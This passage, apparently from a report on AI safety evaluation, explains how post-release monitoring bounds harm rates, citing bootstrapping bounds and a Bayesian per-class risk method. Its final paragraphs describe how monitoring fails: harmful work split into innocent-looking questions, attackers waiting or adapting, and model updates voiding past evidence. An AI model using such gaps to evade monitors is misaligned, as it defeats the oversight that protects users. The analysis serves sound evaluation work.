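Monitoring after release can quickly expose conditions that are rare in tests but common in real use. In the dialect example, 10,000 tests will probably find nothing, but 29 randomly chosen interactions from real use have a 95% chance of including a harmful one. Deployment can also supply far more trials than testing can, so finding no harm can be strong evidence of a lower harm rate. If a monitor that catches at least 80% of harmful interactions finds none in a random sample of a million, the 95% upper bound on their rate is just under four in a million.

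This bound describes the period the developer monitored. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) considers how past safe operation can support confidence in future safety, treating each use as an independent trial with the same probability of a mishap. Under that model, whatever the true rate, the probability that a system completes *N* uses safely and then has a mishap in the next *N*/10 is at most 3.5%. The limit rises to 25% if the next stage is as large as all previous use, so expanding use gradually keeps the limit lower.

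Monitoring can also improve a bound when the developer can't see the harm but can see what kinds of requests people send. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a method that updates a risk estimate as each class of request becomes more or less common. The method gives a class with *t* clean tests an estimated failure rate of 1/(*t* + 2) and multiplies that rate by the class's current share of use. When a poorly tested class becomes more common, the estimate rises and shows where to add tests. The rate of 1/(*t* + 2) is an average under a uniform prior, about a third of the exact 95% limit, so an evaluator who wants a bound should put the observed shares into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula instead.

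Monitoring provides evidence only after people have been exposed to the system. That may be acceptable for offensive language, but not for help with a biological weapon, where the first observed failure could be the catastrophe. Some harms also leave little trace in a conversation. Someone may ask a series of innocent-looking questions and do the rest of the work elsewhere, and a monitor that misses every such case can report no failures indefinitely.

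Attackers can also respond to monitoring, by waiting until access widens or by changing their methods once a developer starts to block them. The model may change too, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that black-box tests can't guarantee a model's behaviour after a later update. A clean record from before an update therefore supports a bound on the new version only if the developer can justify a limit on how much the update changed the model's behaviour.
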